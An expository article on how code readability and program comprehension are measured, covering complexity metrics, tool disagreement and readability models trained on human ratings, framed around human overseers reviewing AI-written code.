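# Measuring code readability and human comprehension of programs

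## What it means for code to be readable, understandable and understood

Code comprehension is working out what a program means from its source code, the text programmers write. Anyone who repairs, extends or reviews existing software has to do this first. *From Code Complexity Metrics to Program Comprehension* (Feitelson, 2023) cites two studies in which comprehension took up 58% and 70% of developers' time, compared with about 5% for editing. Since the 1970s, researchers have tried to measure how hard code is to understand by counting its branches, asking readers to rate it or answer questions about it, and recording readers' eye movements and brain activity.

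AI systems that write software give these measurements a new use. When a model produces a program, an overseer, someone responsible for checking code they may not have written, must judge whether people can understand it. *When AI builds itself*, published by Anthropic in June 2026, reports that the company's AI model Claude had written more than 80% of the code merged into Anthropic's codebase as of May. This is the company's own count of lines that reached production, and it measures only who wrote them.

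Anthropic's standard for good code is that it works and that another engineer can understand it and build on it. As evidence that Claude's code works, Anthropic reports success rates from working sessions, as judged by Claude. Its evidence that engineers can understand the code is staff opinion. Many employees, though not all, think Claude's code was worse than human code in late 2025 and is now roughly level with it. They may well be right, but Anthropic also reports that human code review has become a bottleneck, so these employees presumably have less time to read each line than they used to.

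### Readability, understandability and comprehension

Readability is a reader's judgment of how easy a piece of code is to read, and researchers usually measure it by asking for a rating. Understandability is how far the code lets a given reader work out what it does and why, and they usually test it by giving readers a task. Comprehension is what a particular reader has understood of a particular program.

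Scalabrino, Bavota and colleagues, in *Automatically Assessing Code Understandability*, give four lines of the programming language Java that pull these apart. The first line creates an `AsyncHttpClient`, an object for sending web requests. The second fetches the cookies that belong to a web address:

```java
String cookies = CookieManager.getInstance().getCookie(url);
```

The third line writes those cookies to a log, and the fourth calls `addHeader` to attach them to the request. Most programmers could paraphrase this snippet (a short piece of code, often a single function, that researchers show to readers). The lines are short and the names are ordinary words. Scalabrino and colleagues expect both developers and published readability metrics to rate it as readable.

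A reader who has never used the library behind these calls, however, cannot tell what `getCookie` does when there are no cookies to fetch. It might return null, which represents the absence of a value. It might throw an exception, which interrupts the normal run of the program, or change something elsewhere as a side effect. The four lines don't show which of these happens, and the library's documentation may be poor. So the snippet is readable, but its understandability is high for a developer who knows the library and lower for one who does not. Nobody knows what a particular person has understood until they test that person.

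In the same example, a reader could sincerely report having understood the snippet and then fail a question about null, so self-reports alone are not enough. Perceived understanding is a reader's statement that they understood the code, and actual understanding is their score on questions or tasks about it.

The literature uses these words more loosely. Raymond Buse and Westley Weimer, who trained an early model to predict readability ratings, defined readability as "a human judgment of how easy a text is to understand". De Silva, Kellogg and Chaparro (2026), in *From Absolute to Relative Code Comprehensibility Prediction*, quote that definition and then separate two things it combines: how easily a reader can process the text and syntax, and how well the reader can build a mental model of the program's behaviour. Feitelson objects that Buse and Weimer's model captures perceived understandability,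 since that is what they asked their raters about.

Other authors write "comprehensibility", which Wyrich (2023), in *Source Code Comprehension*, treats as a synonym of understandability. He also cites evidence, from code and from ordinary prose, that readability and comprehensibility do not necessarily correlate. An overseer who receives a "readability score" should therefore check what the researchers asked their raters before interpreting it.

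### Comprehension as a latent variable

Comprehension is a latent variable, which means that researchers can only infer it from its effects, as a teacher infers a grasp of algebra from exam answers. Wyrich defines source code comprehension as a person's intentional act of inferring what code means, and their "degree of accomplishment" in doing so. The degree lies on a spectrum, although people tend to talk as if someone either understood or did not. The meaning has at least three dimensions: what the code does, what it should do, and what its author intended.

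Researchers measure the latent variable indirectly, through proxies. *On the Reliability of Code Comprehension Proxies* (Arvan, De Silva and colleagues, 2026) describes a proxy as a task combined with a measure. For example, a reader predicts what a function will return for a given input, and the researcher records how long the answer took or whether it was right. Accurate timing cannot make up for a vague or trivial question. In the paper's count of studies up to March 2026, 80 used correctness, 50 used time, 37 used subjective ratings and 30 used physiological recordings.

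Researchers can check a proxy for comprehension only against other proxies, because they cannot measure comprehension directly. Wyrich complains that most experiments avoid this problem by treating whatever their tasks measure as comprehension. By his account, the few studies that compared common measures mostly found no correlation between them.

Arvan and colleagues try to get around this by using agreement among experienced engineers as the reference point. Five engineers ranked eight Java functions from easiest to hardest over three rounds of anonymous discussion. This seems sensible, though the researchers acknowledge that the ranking is still a stand-in. The ranking is also only relative, so an overseer can learn from it which of two functions is easier to understand, but not whether either is easy enough to approve.

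Any score a researcher obtains depends on the code, the reader and the task. Scalabrino and colleagues compared how much test scores varied between readers of the same snippet with how much they varied between snippets for the same reader. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average variance was 0.13 between readers and 0.12 between snippets, which suggests that the reader affected scores about as much as the snippet did.

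The task matters too, as the cookie snippet shows. Someone who only has to summarise it can do so from the names, but someone who has to rule out a crash must know about null. Someone looking for leaks of private data needs to find out who can read the log, because cookies often hold login credentials. A certificate that code is understandable would therefore have to name the readers and the task, and give an error rate.

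### How people read programs

Much of the reader's influence comes from what they already know, and Wyrich traces two accounts from around 1980 of how readers use that knowledge. In the bottom-up account, which Shneiderman and Mayer published in 1979, a programmer recognises what a group of statements does and then treats the group as a single chunk. The programmer combines small chunks into larger ones until the whole program makes sense. In the top-down account, which Brooks worked out by 1983, the reader guesses early what the program is for, then looks for cues in the code that confirm or refute the guess. Brooks called these cues beacons. In the cookie snippet, `addHeader` is a beacon for readers who have written web software but is little help to others.

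Later experiments supported parts of both accounts. Experts recalled larger chunks of code than novices did, and beacons mainly helped experienced readers. Koenemann and Robertson concluded in 1991 that people read mostly top-down, and go through the code piece by piece where their expectations turn out to be wrong or where a passage is directly relevant to their task. They also found that people read only what they think they need. But in a 1987 study by Littman and colleagues, developers who traced the program systematically modified it more successfully than those who read as needed.

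Expectations can also produce confident mistakes. Feitelson describes an experiment with 220 professional developers in which one task was to list the values that a loop's counter would take. A loop repeats instructions, and programmers conventionally count from 0 up to, but not including, a number n. For the conventional loop, correct answers took about 17 seconds and around 10% of answers were wrong. For a loop that started at 1 and also stopped one step early, correct answers took about as long, but more than half of the answers were wrong. Many developers apparently assumed it was the conventional loop, an effect that would have been missed by measuring only the time of correct answers.

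Names can mislead in a similar way. In another experiment that Feitelson reports, nine professional developers tried to work out what functions from popular projects did. Some saw the original variable names and others saw the letters a, b, c and so on. For one function, the original names cut the time from 12–22 minutes to 2–7. For another, they made no difference to the time, and the two people who misunderstood the function had both seen the original names. Nine people are too few to establish how often this happens. But the programmers who chose those names were presumably trying to be helpful, and a metric calculated from the code alone can't detect how a given reader will interpret a name. An overseer who skims a long, conventional-looking program could likewise misread the places where it departs from convention.

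### Statistics for comparing the measures

Researchers usually check whether two measures agree by calculating a correlation coefficient, a number between −1 and 1. Pearson's r shows how closely paired values follow a straight line. It is the covariance of the two quantities divided by the product of their standard deviations. If every extra branch in a function added exactly ten seconds to its reading time, r between the number of branches and reading time would be 1.

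Kendall's tau looks only at order. It takes every possible pair of snippets and compares how two rankings order that pair:

τ = (C − D) / (C + D)

C is the number of pairs that both rankings put in the same order, and D is the number they put in opposite orders. Eight snippets make 28 pairs. If the rankings agree on 26 and conflict on 2, tau is 24/28, or 0.86. A variant, tau-b, corrects for ties.

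Arvan and colleagues used tau-b to compare their experts' ranking of eight functions with the results of 44 students on the same functions. Tau-b was 0.86 for the time students needed to predict a function's output and −0.37 for their accuracy on questions about syntax, such as whether a certain name appears in a condition. The negative value means that students tended to answer the syntax questions better on the functions the experts thought harder. With only eight functions, these values are sensitive to small changes, and tau falls by 0.07 if a single pair switches from agreement to conflict.

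To judge the size of a correlation, Scalabrino and colleagues cite guidelines by the statistician Jacob Cohen. As they state them, a coefficient below 0.1 (ignoring the sign) means no correlation, 0.1 to 0.3 is small, 0.3 to 0.7 is medium, and 0.7 or more is strong. These cutoffs are conventions, and many authors call an r of 0.5 large. Tau tends to be lower than r on the same data. For two quantities that jointly follow a normal distribution, an r of 0.5 corresponds to a tau of about 0.33. With an r of 0.3, which counts as medium under these guidelines, a straight-line prediction from one quantity accounts for only 9% of the variance in the other.

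Other studies train a model to sort snippets into classes, such as hard and easy, and they need different numbers. F1 combines precision (the share of the model's "hard" verdicts that are right) with recall (the share of the truly hard snippets that it catches):

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Suppose 12 snippets are hard, and a model flags 10 snippets as hard, 6 of them correctly. Its precision is 0.6, its recall is 0.5 and its F1 is 0.55. F1 depends heavily on which class the researcher scores. If 80 snippets in 100 are easy, a model that labels every snippet "easy" earns an F1 of 0.89 on the easy class and 0 on the hard one.

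Most classifiers give each snippet a score, and the user decides how high the score must be before a snippet counts as hard. The area under the curve, or AUC, measures performance without fixing that threshold. As the threshold varies, the curve plots the share of hard snippets that the model catches against the share of easy ones that it wrongly flags. The area under it equals the probability that a randomly chosen hard snippet scores higher than a randomly chosen easy one, so 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. With an AUC of 0.72, for example, the model ranks 72 in 100 such pairs correctly. An overseer would still have to pick a threshold, and the AUC alone does not show how many hard snippets the model would then miss.

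## Calculating complexity metrics from source code

A complexity metric is a number that a tool calculates from source code alone. Calculating one doesn't require recruiting readers or marking their answers, so a team can run it on every function an AI system writes. Researchers have proposed hundreds of these metrics, but four appear repeatedly: lines of code, McCabe's cyclomatic complexity, Halstead's measures and SonarSource's Cognitive Complexity. *Can Agents Design Libraries for Agents?* (Orlanski, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) used all four to compare AI agents' programs with reference solutions that experts had polished.

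The rules are easiest to see on a short Python function:

```python
def count_high(rows, limit):
    count = 0
    for row in rows:
        if row is None:
            continue
        if row.score > limit and row.ok:
            count += 1
    return count
```

The function goes through a list of rows. If a row is `None`, Python's marker for a missing value, `continue` moves on to the next row. Otherwise the function adds one to `count` when the row's score is above the limit and its `ok` field is true.

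### Lines of code

A line count measures a program's size, and by the 1970s some companies limited it to keep programs manageable. McCabe (1976), in *A Complexity Measure*, mentions limits of 50 lines at IBM and two pages at TRW.

Even lines of code can be counted in different ways. *Introduction to Code Metrics*, from the documentation for the Python measuring tool Radon, distinguishes LOC (all lines), SLOC (lines without blanks, comments and multi-line strings) and LLOC (logical lines, each containing exactly one statement). `count_high` has 8 lines by all three counts. Putting `if row is None: continue` on a single line reduces LOC and SLOC to 7 but leaves LLOC at 8. Orlanski and colleagues ran a standard formatter over every program before counting, which removes most differences in layout.

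A formatter can't remove differences of style, though. The whole body of the function also fits into one statement:

```python
return sum(1 for row in rows if row is not None and row.score > limit and row.ok)
```

The function is now two lines long and returns the same answers. Whether it is easier to understand depends on the reader. Feitelson remarks that "born Python" developers are used to implicit loops like this one, but that people who come from more explicit languages have trouble with them.

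### Cyclomatic complexity

McCabe, who worked at the US National Security Agency, wanted a number that would "identify software modules that will be difficult to test or maintain", so that programmers could break those modules up. He thought length was the wrong thing to limit. His example was a 50-line program made of 25 consecutive IF statements. Each IF doubles the number of routes through the program, so there could be 2²⁵, or about 33.5 million, and nobody would test more than a few.

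He couldn't simply count the routes, because a program with a loop may have infinitely many. So he counted independent paths, a limited set from which one can build every other path by combination. To find the number, draw the program as a graph. Each node is a block of code that runs straight through, and each edge is a possible move from one block to another. Then:

v = e − n + 2p

Here e is the number of edges, n is the number of nodes and p is the number of separate graphs, which is 1 for a single function. `count_high` has six nodes: the initial assignment, the loop test, the test for `None`, the test of score and `ok`, the addition, and the return. Eight edges connect them, so v = 8 − 6 + 2 = 4. Four inputs follow one set of independent paths: an empty list, a list with a missing row, a list with a row that fails the second test, and a list with a row that passes it.

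McCabe also proved that counting the decisions and adding one gives the same result. The loop and the two `if` statements make three decisions, which again gives 4. But he noted that `IF C1 AND C2` is equivalent to one IF inside another, and in practice he counted each condition separately. The `and` then adds one, so `count_high` scores 5. Both figures are in use. Glenford Myers proposed giving both as an interval, from the score from counting decisions to the score from counting conditions, which would be 4:5 for this function.

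Cyclomatic complexity depends only on the number of decisions in the code. A function with no branches scores 1 whether it has three statements or three hundred. Adding an `else` to an `if` doesn't change the score either, because the `if` has already created the fork and the number of independent paths to test stays the same. *A critique of cyclomatic complexity as a software metric* (Shepperd, 1988) points out that ignoring `else` is a serious fault only if the metric is supposed to capture how hard code is to comprehend.

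McCabe's evidence linking the score to unreliable code was informal. He measured 24 Fortran subroutines from a large graphics system and found scores as high as 64. The project's members then told him they had picked those subroutines because they were troublesome, and their ranking by reliability closely matched his ranking by complexity. He reports no correlation coefficient, and the members may have seen his scores before making their ranking. The match also doesn't show that the score measures readability, since a subroutine can be unreliable without being hard to read.

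### Halstead's volume, difficulty and effort

Maurice Halstead published his measures in 1977 as part of an attempt to find measurable properties of software and the relations between them. He counted tokens, the smallest meaningful pieces of a program, and divided them into operators, which do something, and operands, which have something done to them. The formulas use four counts:

η₁ = distinct operators, η₂ = distinct operands

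N₁ = all uses of operators, N₂ = all uses of operands

Volume V = (N₁ + N₂) × log₂(η₁ + η₂)

Difficulty D = (η₁ / 2) × (N₂ / η₂)

Effort E = D × V

Volume is roughly the number of bits needed to encode the program if every distinct token has a code of the same length. Difficulty rises when a program uses more distinct operators or repeats its operands more often.

Applying these formulas requires first deciding what counts as an operator. In the figures below, every name and literal value (`None`, 0 and 1) counts as an operand. Every other keyword, symbol and punctuation mark counts as an operator, and a pair of parentheses counts as one. Line breaks and indentation count as neither.

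`count_high` then has 15 distinct operators: `def`, the parentheses, the comma, the colon, `=`, `for`, `in`, `if`, `is`, `continue`, the dot, `>`, `and`, `+=` and `return`. It uses them 20 times in total. It has 10 distinct operands, which it uses 17 times in total. So the volume is 37 × log₂ 25, or about 172. The difficulty is 7.5 × 1.7, or 12.75, and the effort is about 2,191.

Halstead also converted effort into time. Dividing effort by 18 is supposed to give the seconds needed to write the program, about two minutes here. That figure is not absurd, but it is very sensitive to the counting convention. If a tool counts only comparisons, logic and arithmetic, together with the values they directly act on, the function has four operators (`is`, `>`, `and` and `+=`) and seven operands, each used once. Its volume drops to 38, its difficulty to 2 and its effort to 76, so the same function would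 take about four seconds to write. Shepperd noted that researchers had already had trouble with Halstead's counting rules and had criticized the psychological model behind his measures.

### Cognitive Complexity

SonarSource, a company that makes code-analysis tools, introduced Cognitive Complexity in 2017. Its designer, Campbell, accepts McCabe's metric as a measure of how many tests a method (a function grouped with related data in a class) needs, but not of how hard the method is to understand (*Cognitive Complexity*, 2023). She meant her metric to match programmers' intuitions about how much mental effort it takes to follow the control flow, the order in which statements run.

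The rules work as follows:

- Each break in the straight top-to-bottom flow adds one point. Loops, `if`, `switch`, `catch` and the conditional operator all count as breaks.
- Most of these structures cost one more point for every level of nesting around them. A loop inside a loop costs 2, and an `if` inside both costs 3.
- `else` and `else if` add one point each with no surcharge for nesting, since the reader has already paid that cost at the `if`.
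- A run of identical logical operators adds one point however long it is, so `a && b && c && d` costs the same as `a && b`. Switching from "and" to "or" starts a new run.
- Recursion, where a function calls itself directly or through others, adds a point, and so does a jump to a label.
- Declaring a method costs nothing, and neither does calling one. Early returns and plain `continue` statements are also free, because Campbell thinks early exits often make code clearer.

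For `count_high` the points compare with McCabe's like this:

| Part of the function | Cyclomatic complexity | Cognitive Complexity |
|---|---|---|
| The function itself | 1 | 0 |
| `for row in rows` | 1 | 1 |
| `if row is None` | 1 | 2 |
| `continue` | 0 | 0 |
| `if row.score > limit …` | 1 | 2 |
| `and` | 0 or 1 | 1 |
| Total | 4 or 5 | 6 |

Campbell compares two methods that have the same cyclomatic complexity, 4, but different Cognitive Complexity. `getWords` uses a `switch` to turn a number into "one", "a couple", "a few" or "lots". Its Cognitive Complexity is 1, because the whole `switch` counts once. `sumOfPrimes` has a loop inside a loop, with an `if` inside the inner loop and a labelled `continue` that jumps back to the outer loop. Its Cognitive Complexity is 7, made up of 1 for the outer loop, 2 for the inner loop, 3 for the `if` and 1 for the jump.

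Most programmers would probably agree that `sumOfPrimes` is harder. Campbell relies on such agreement to justify her weights, calling it "intuitively obvious" that nesting makes code harder. Shepperd had objected to this kind of argument long before. He wrote that if intuition can be trusted to judge complexity, nobody needs a metric, and if it can't, it can't validate one either.

SonarSource checked 22 open-source projects to see whether developers fixed the code that its tool flagged, and reported an acceptance rate of 77%, according to *An Empirical Validation of Cognitive Complexity* (Muñoz Barón, Wyrich and Wagner, 2020). This is evidence that developers act on the warnings, but they may have done so only to make the warnings go away, rather than because they agreed that the code was hard to understand. The paper's own analysis found that Cognitive Complexity scores correlate with reading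 time, but the results for correct answers were mixed.

The weights matter because different structures can do the same job. Feitelson gives several versions of code that tests whether a number falls within certain ranges. Under Campbell's rules, the version with nested `if` statements scores 11 and the version that loops over an array scores 4. Yet developers in Feitelson's experiment took about 17 seconds on average with nested `if` statements and 35 with the loop. He suggests giving loops about double the weight of `if` statements as a first estimate, and says many more experiments are needed.

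### Choosing what and how to count

Two more versions of `count_high` return the same results as the original but show how much a score can depend on the rule a team picks. One replaces the `continue` with a nested `if row is not None`, and the other puts all three conditions into a single `if`.

| Version | Lines | Cyclomatic, decisions only | Cyclomatic, each condition | Cognitive Complexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
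| With `continue` | 8 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
| Nested `if` | 7 | 4 | 5 | 7 |
| One combined `if` | 6 | 3 | 5 | 4 |

If every condition is counted, cyclomatic complexity is the same for all three versions, because each contains the same decisions. Cognitive Complexity gives the nested version nearly twice the score of the combined one. *AST-Based Automated Elimination of break and continue Statements in Java Code* (2026) treats `break` and `continue` themselves as a source of cognitive load, although in Campbell's Cognitive Complexity the plain forms add nothing to the score.

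There is more disagreement about how to count newer language features, since McCabe was writing about Fortran. Radon adds a point to cyclomatic complexity for each `assert`, `with` and comprehension (the implicit loop in the one-line version of `count_high`). *Scaling the Scaling Logic* (2026) also counts `with` and comprehensions but doesn't list `assert`. Campbell's specification doesn't mention comprehensions, so on a literal reading the one-line version has a Cognitive Complexity of 1, for its run of `and` operators.

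People have disagreed for decades about how to count a `switch` statement. McCabe counted a statement with N cases as N − 1 decisions. Wilfred Hansen wanted to count it once, and others suggested the logarithm of N. Verifysoft's *Measurement of McCabe Metrics with Testwell CMT++ and CMTJava* describes a tool that counts neighbouring cases once if no code separates them. Even specialists make mistakes, as Campbell did in *Cognitive Complexity, Because Testability != Understandability*, the post that introduced her metric. She gave the method `getWords` a cyclomatic complexity of 4, but it had only two cases and a default, so McCabe's rule gives 3. The white paper's change log records a correction in February 2017, and the method now has a third case.

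Tools that implement Cognitive Complexity also differ, even though the metric has a written specification. Campbell adds one point for each function in a cycle of functions that call one another. Qt's *Metric-CognitiveComplexity* describes a tool that gives each function in a cycle as many points as there are functions in the cycle. If three functions call one another in a circle, Qt's tool adds 3 points to each, while Campbell's rule seems to add 1.

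A team must also decide whether to score functions or files. Under McCabe's formula, the score of a file or class is the sum of its functions' scores, and every function adds at least 1. Campbell's example class `Fruit`, which only stores and returns a name, has three methods and no decisions, so its cyclomatic complexity is 3 and its Cognitive Complexity is 0. A large file of such methods could have the same cyclomatic total as a small file full of difficult logic. *Do internal software quality tools measure validated metrics?* (2019) found that tools do not all report at the same level, so two published averages may refer to different units of code.

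Thresholds vary just as much. McCabe used a limit of 10 per module, which he called "reasonable, but not magical", and made an exception for large case statements. Verifysoft recommends 15 for a function and 100 for a file. For Cognitive Complexity, SonarSource recommends at most 15 per method, while LLVM's *readability-function-cognitive-complexity* check for C and C++ code defaults to 25. Two methods in Campbell's worked examples exceed SonarSource's recommended limit but would pass under LLVM's default. One, from SonarSource's own Java analyser, scores 19, and the other, from its main product, SonarQube, scores 20.

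Some teams combine several metrics into one score. *LLM Agent-Assisted Reverse Engineering with Quantitative Readability Metrics* (2026) starts at 1 and subtracts penalties for cyclomatic complexity (weighted 0.5), nesting (0.3) and length (0.2). The penalties reach their maximum at a complexity of 20, eight levels of nesting and 200 lines. `count_high` scores 0.79 if the `and` counts toward its complexity. The paper justifies the 200-line limit partly on the grounds that functions should fit on a screen, but few screens show 200 lines.

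An older composite, the Maintainability Index, uses Halstead volume V, cyclomatic complexity G and source lines L:

MI = 171 − 5.2 ln V − 0.23 G − 16.2 ln L

A higher maintainability index is supposed to be better, and `count_high` scores 109. With the other terms fixed, doubling the number of lines lowers the index by 11.2, about as much as adding 49 decisions. Most people who see the score presumably don't know that. Radon calculates a variant of the index, but its documentation describes it as "very experimental" and advises users to take it less seriously than the other metrics.

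### How far tools disagree

Lefever, Cai and colleagues (2021), in *On the Lack of Consensus Among Technical Debt Detection Tools*, ran six tools on 14,795 files from ten open-source Java projects. They added the sixth tool as a reference after finding that three of the original five gave different sizes for the same files. They compared each pair of measures by Pearson's r and by how many files were among the 20 worst in each project on both measures.

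Correlations for size were between 0.95 and 1.00, but complexity was less consistent. The complexity scores from Designite and Succinct Code Counter had an average correlation of 0.91, yet their lists of the 20 most complex files had only 13.5 files in common on average. A team reviewing 20 files would therefore review six or seven different ones depending on which tool it used. A third tool, Structure101, measures complexity by counting dependencies inside a file. Its scores had a correlation of 0.61 with Succinct Code Counter's, and their top-20 lists had about 11 files in common. A high correlation across thousands of files, most of them presumably simple, can therefore hide considerable disagreement about the few that most need attention.

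Complexity scores can be hard to compare across programming languages because the counting rules or tools may differ. *Early Career Developers' Perceptions of Code Understandability* (2023) notes that SonarQube calculates cyclomatic complexity slightly differently across languages. *Not All Code Is Equal* (2026) uses Radon for Python and a different tool for JavaScript, so some of the difference between the two languages' scores could come from the tools. Anyone who publishes a score should name the tool, its version and the counting rules, and an overseer should only compare scores that share all three.

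### What the metrics leave out

Even if every tool agreed on the score of `count_high`, renaming `count`, `row` and `limit` to `a`, `b` and `c` throughout would leave all four metrics unchanged. Halstead's formulas use the number of distinct names but not the words themselves. Yet Feitelson's naming experiment showed that the choice of names can make a function much quicker to understand.

The metrics also leave out what a reader needs to know about libraries. The four-line cookie snippet in which `getCookie` might return null contains no branches, so as a function body it would have a cyclomatic complexity of 1 and a Cognitive Complexity of 0, the lowest possible scores, even though the library call makes it difficult. SonarSource defends not counting method calls by arguing that a well-chosen name summarises the code behind it, and that readers can look at the called function if they need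 more. This seems reasonable when the name is accurate and the called code is available and clear, but the metric can't detect whether these conditions hold.

The same problem arises between files. In Python, `row.ok` may read a stored value or run a method in another file that queries a database. `count_high` scores 6 either way. Some tools do count links between files. Archinaut, one of the six in Lefever and colleagues' study, reports how many files a given file depends on and how many tend to change with it. An overseer could use those counts to decide where else to look, but they don't show whether the connections are easy to follow.

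Shepperd describes an argument by Humphreys that programmers often move logic from branches into data by replacing a chain of `if` statements with a decision table. This sharply reduces cyclomatic complexity, but the program has the same boundary cases and needs about as much testing. A reader must now study the table to understand what the program does.

None of the metrics reflects what the code is for. Each row might be the result of one run in an AI safety experiment, with `None` for a run that crashed. `count_high` would then skip the crashed runs without recording how many there were. If the researchers divided the count by the total number of runs, they would be treating every crash as a run that didn't exceed the limit, which might be what they intended or might bias the result. Changing `>` to `<` would reverse the score test, and again all four metrics would stay the same.

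Finally, none of the formulas takes the reader into account. *GazePrinter* (2026) observes that cyclomatic and Cognitive Complexity both stay the same for a programmer over time, although the programmer's goal while reading affects mental load. `count_high` would score 6 both for the engineer who wrote it last week and for a new colleague who has never heard of `row.ok`.

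## Building a readability score from human ratings

Complexity metrics are based on their designers' views about what makes code hard, whereas readability models are based on readers' ratings. Researchers choose code snippets, ask people to rate how readable each one is, and extract features (numbers that describe measurable properties of each snippet). They then train a classifier to find which features go with high ratings, and test it on snippets not used in training.

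In *Learning a Metric for Code Readability* (2010), Buse and Weimer describe what they call the first general readability metric for source code. Later researchers have reused their ratings and copied much of their method.

### Choosing snippets and collecting ratings

Buse and Weimer kept the snippets very short so that people would judge the surface of the code separately from the difficulty of the problem it solves. Each snippet contains exactly three simple statements, such as assignments, function calls or returns, plus any comments, blank lines, function headers or `if` and `for` lines that come before or between them. In a Java translation of `count_high`, the first seven lines would qualify as a snippet, and a rater would not see what the function returns. A tool extracted 100 such snippets, averaging 7.7 lines, from five open-source Java projects.

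The raters were 120 computer science students at the University of Virginia: 17 in first-year courses, 63 in second-year courses, 30 in third- or fourth-year courses and 10 graduate students. Each saw the same 100 snippets in the same order and scored each one from 1 (less readable) to 5 (more readable). Buse and Weimer deliberately gave them no criteria, and defined readability on a help page only as the student's own judgment of how easy the code was to understand. They collected almost 12,000 ratings but did not test whether the students had understood the snippets.

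### How far the raters agreed

Buse and Weimer averaged the 120 ratings of each snippet and checked how closely each student's ratings followed the averages. They measured this mainly with Spearman's rho, which is Pearson's r calculated on ranks instead of raw values. The mean rho was 0.55, which they consider moderate to strong for a study of people.

This method makes agreement look higher than it is between individuals, because averaging cancels out personal tastes. Shape of Code's blog post *Agreement between code readability ratings given by students* reanalyses the data and compares the students in pairs. The mean rho was about 0.20 in the first year, 0.34 in the second, and 0.37 in the third and fourth.

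Groups of students agreed with each other much more than individual students did. When Shape of Code combined the rankings within each year, Kendall's tau was 0.82 between the second-year students and the third- and fourth-year students. Tau was between 0.63 and 0.66 when one of the groups was first-year students. So a model could predict a group's average opinion well but still predict an individual overseer's opinion poorly.

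### Turning the ratings into a classifier

Buse and Weimer computed 25 features from 19 properties of the text. For some properties, such as comments, blank lines, loops and `if` statements, they used only the average per line. For others, such as line length, indentation and the number of identifiers (names), they used both the average and the highest value on any line. For example, `count_high` has an average line length of about 23 characters and a maximum of 40.

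Next they divided the snippets into two classes. The average ratings formed two clusters with a dip between them at about 3.14, so they labeled snippets below 3.14 "less readable" and the rest "more readable". This simplifies the training but loses information, because a snippet averaging 3.1 gets the same label as one averaging 2 and a different label from one averaging 3.2.

Buse and Weimer then trained ten kinds of classifier and tested them with ten-fold cross-validation. They divided the snippets randomly into ten groups, trained on nine and tested on the tenth, and repeated this until every group had been the test set. They ran the whole procedure ten times, with a different random division each time. The best classifiers put 75% to 80% of the snippets in the right class, with F1 scores above 0.8. A classifier that always answered "more readable" would have had an F1 score of 0.67.

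The probability a classifier gives that a snippet is "more readable" can also serve as a score. For one of the best classifiers, the scores had a rho of 0.71 with the average ratings, compared with 0.55 for the average student. Buse and Weimer conclude that the metric is "just as good" as a human. That is true for predicting the average of 120 opinions, but the students were giving their own opinions rather than trying to predict an average. The comparison also uses the averages on which Buse and Weimer had trained the classifier, so it may overstate how well the classifier performs.

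Buse and Weimer also ran the model on 15 Java projects with a combined 2.2 million lines, to see whether functions with low scores had more problems. Of the functions that the model classed as less readable, 90% on average had a warning from FindBugs, a tool that looks for likely bugs. The model classed 48% of the functions with warnings as less readable. However, Buse and Weimer had first balanced the numbers of functions with and without warnings. Most functions in a real project have no warnings, so a larger share of those classed as less readable would be false alarms.

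### Which features predicted the ratings

To compare the features, Buse and Weimer retrained the classifier on one feature at a time and scaled the results so that the best feature scored 100%. That was the average number of identifiers per line, followed by average line length at 96%. Code with more identifiers per line or longer lines tended to get lower ratings, while blank lines were strongly associated with higher ones. Comments scored only 33%, perhaps because programmers tend to comment code that is already hard to read, which offsets the help the comments give.

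Loops and `if` statements, which largely determine cyclomatic and Cognitive Complexity, did little to predict the ratings. In the 15 projects, the readability score was also at most weakly correlated with cyclomatic complexity. Branches may still matter to readers, since Buse and Weimer deliberately chose short snippets to keep complexity out, and a snippet with three simple statements has little room for nested logic.

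The average length of identifiers scored 0%. Buse and Weimer therefore question the movement towards long, descriptive names, but length is a poor measure of how descriptive a name is. In *Attributes Influencing the Reading and Comprehension of Source Code*, Ribeiro and Travassos (2018) asked 38 undergraduates to judge Python snippets. Both the less experienced and the more experienced students preferred long identifiers made of complete words.

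Buse and Weimer also warn against treating the features as advice. For example, blank lines predict high ratings, but adding five after every line of code would not necessarily make people find it more readable.

### Posnett's formula

Twenty-five features are a lot for 100 snippets. A common rule of thumb is to have 10 to 20 examples per feature, because with fewer a model can fit chance patterns in the data. In *A Simpler Model of Software Readability* (2011), Posnett, Hindle and Devanbu therefore tried to predict the same ratings with as few features as possible.

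They started with size. Models that used only the numbers of lines, characters and words classified 63% to 65% of the snippets correctly, compared with 75% for Buse and Weimer's features (averaged over ten kinds of classifier). Adding Halstead's volume made the difference. Together, volume and the number of lines explained about half of the variance in the average ratings and beat the 25 features. Halstead's difficulty and effort added nothing significant. A third feature, byte entropy, helped a little:

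z = 8.87 − 0.033V + 0.40L − 1.5H

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

V is Halstead's volume and L is the number of lines. H is the byte entropy, which measures how evenly the text is spread over different characters. It is the sum of −p log₂ p over all the characters, where p is each character's share of the text. A score above 0.5 means "more readable".

`count_high` has 8 lines and a volume of about 172. It contains 190 characters including line breaks, and 70 of them are spaces, so its entropy is fairly low, at 3.73. This gives z = 8.87 − 5.67 + 3.20 − 5.60 = 0.80 and a score of 0.69. The formula comes from Java snippets and `count_high` is in Python, so the exact value shouldn't be taken seriously, but it is useful to see how the score changes when the function does:

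| Version of `count_high` | Volume | Lines | Entropy | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 172 | 8 | 3.73 | 0.69 |
| `count`, `row` and `limit` renamed `a`, `b` and `c` | 172 | 8 | 3.57 | 0.74 |
| Three blank lines added | 172 | 11 | 3.74 | 0.88 |
| Body written as one statement | 134 | 2 | 4.24 | 0.25 |
| Two copies, one after the other | 344 | 16 | 3.73 | 0.16 |

Replacing meaningful names with single letters raises the score, and so does adding blank lines. The score also depends on the convention for counting Halstead's tokens. The original function would score 0.99 under the narrower convention that gave it a volume of 38.

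The last row of the table shows a problem with length. Two copies of a function are more to read than one, but it is odd to call the pair unreadable if each copy is readable. Volume and lines both grow with length, so in long code one of them usually outweighs everything else. For example, ten copies of `count_high` would score less than one in a billion.

Posnett and colleagues looked for this problem in Lucene, an open-source search library. Both models were based on ratings of snippets only 4 to 11 lines long. Buse and Weimer's model classified every function longer than about 200 lines as less readable. The simpler model classified some long functions as readable and others as unreadable, but beyond a certain size nearly all its scores were extreme. It classified only one class longer than about 250 lines as readable. Nobody had collected human ratings of long code, so the researchers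 couldn't tell whether any of these classifications were right.

### Longer code and more languages

For *A General Software Readability Model*, Dorn collected readability ratings of 360 code samples from open-source projects in Java, Python and CUDA, a language for programming graphics processors. A third of the samples had about 10 lines, a third about 30 and a third about 50. Dorn recruited raters through an online programming course and a Reddit forum. At least one sample was rated by each of 5,468 people, 1,091 of whom reported more than five years of industry experience.

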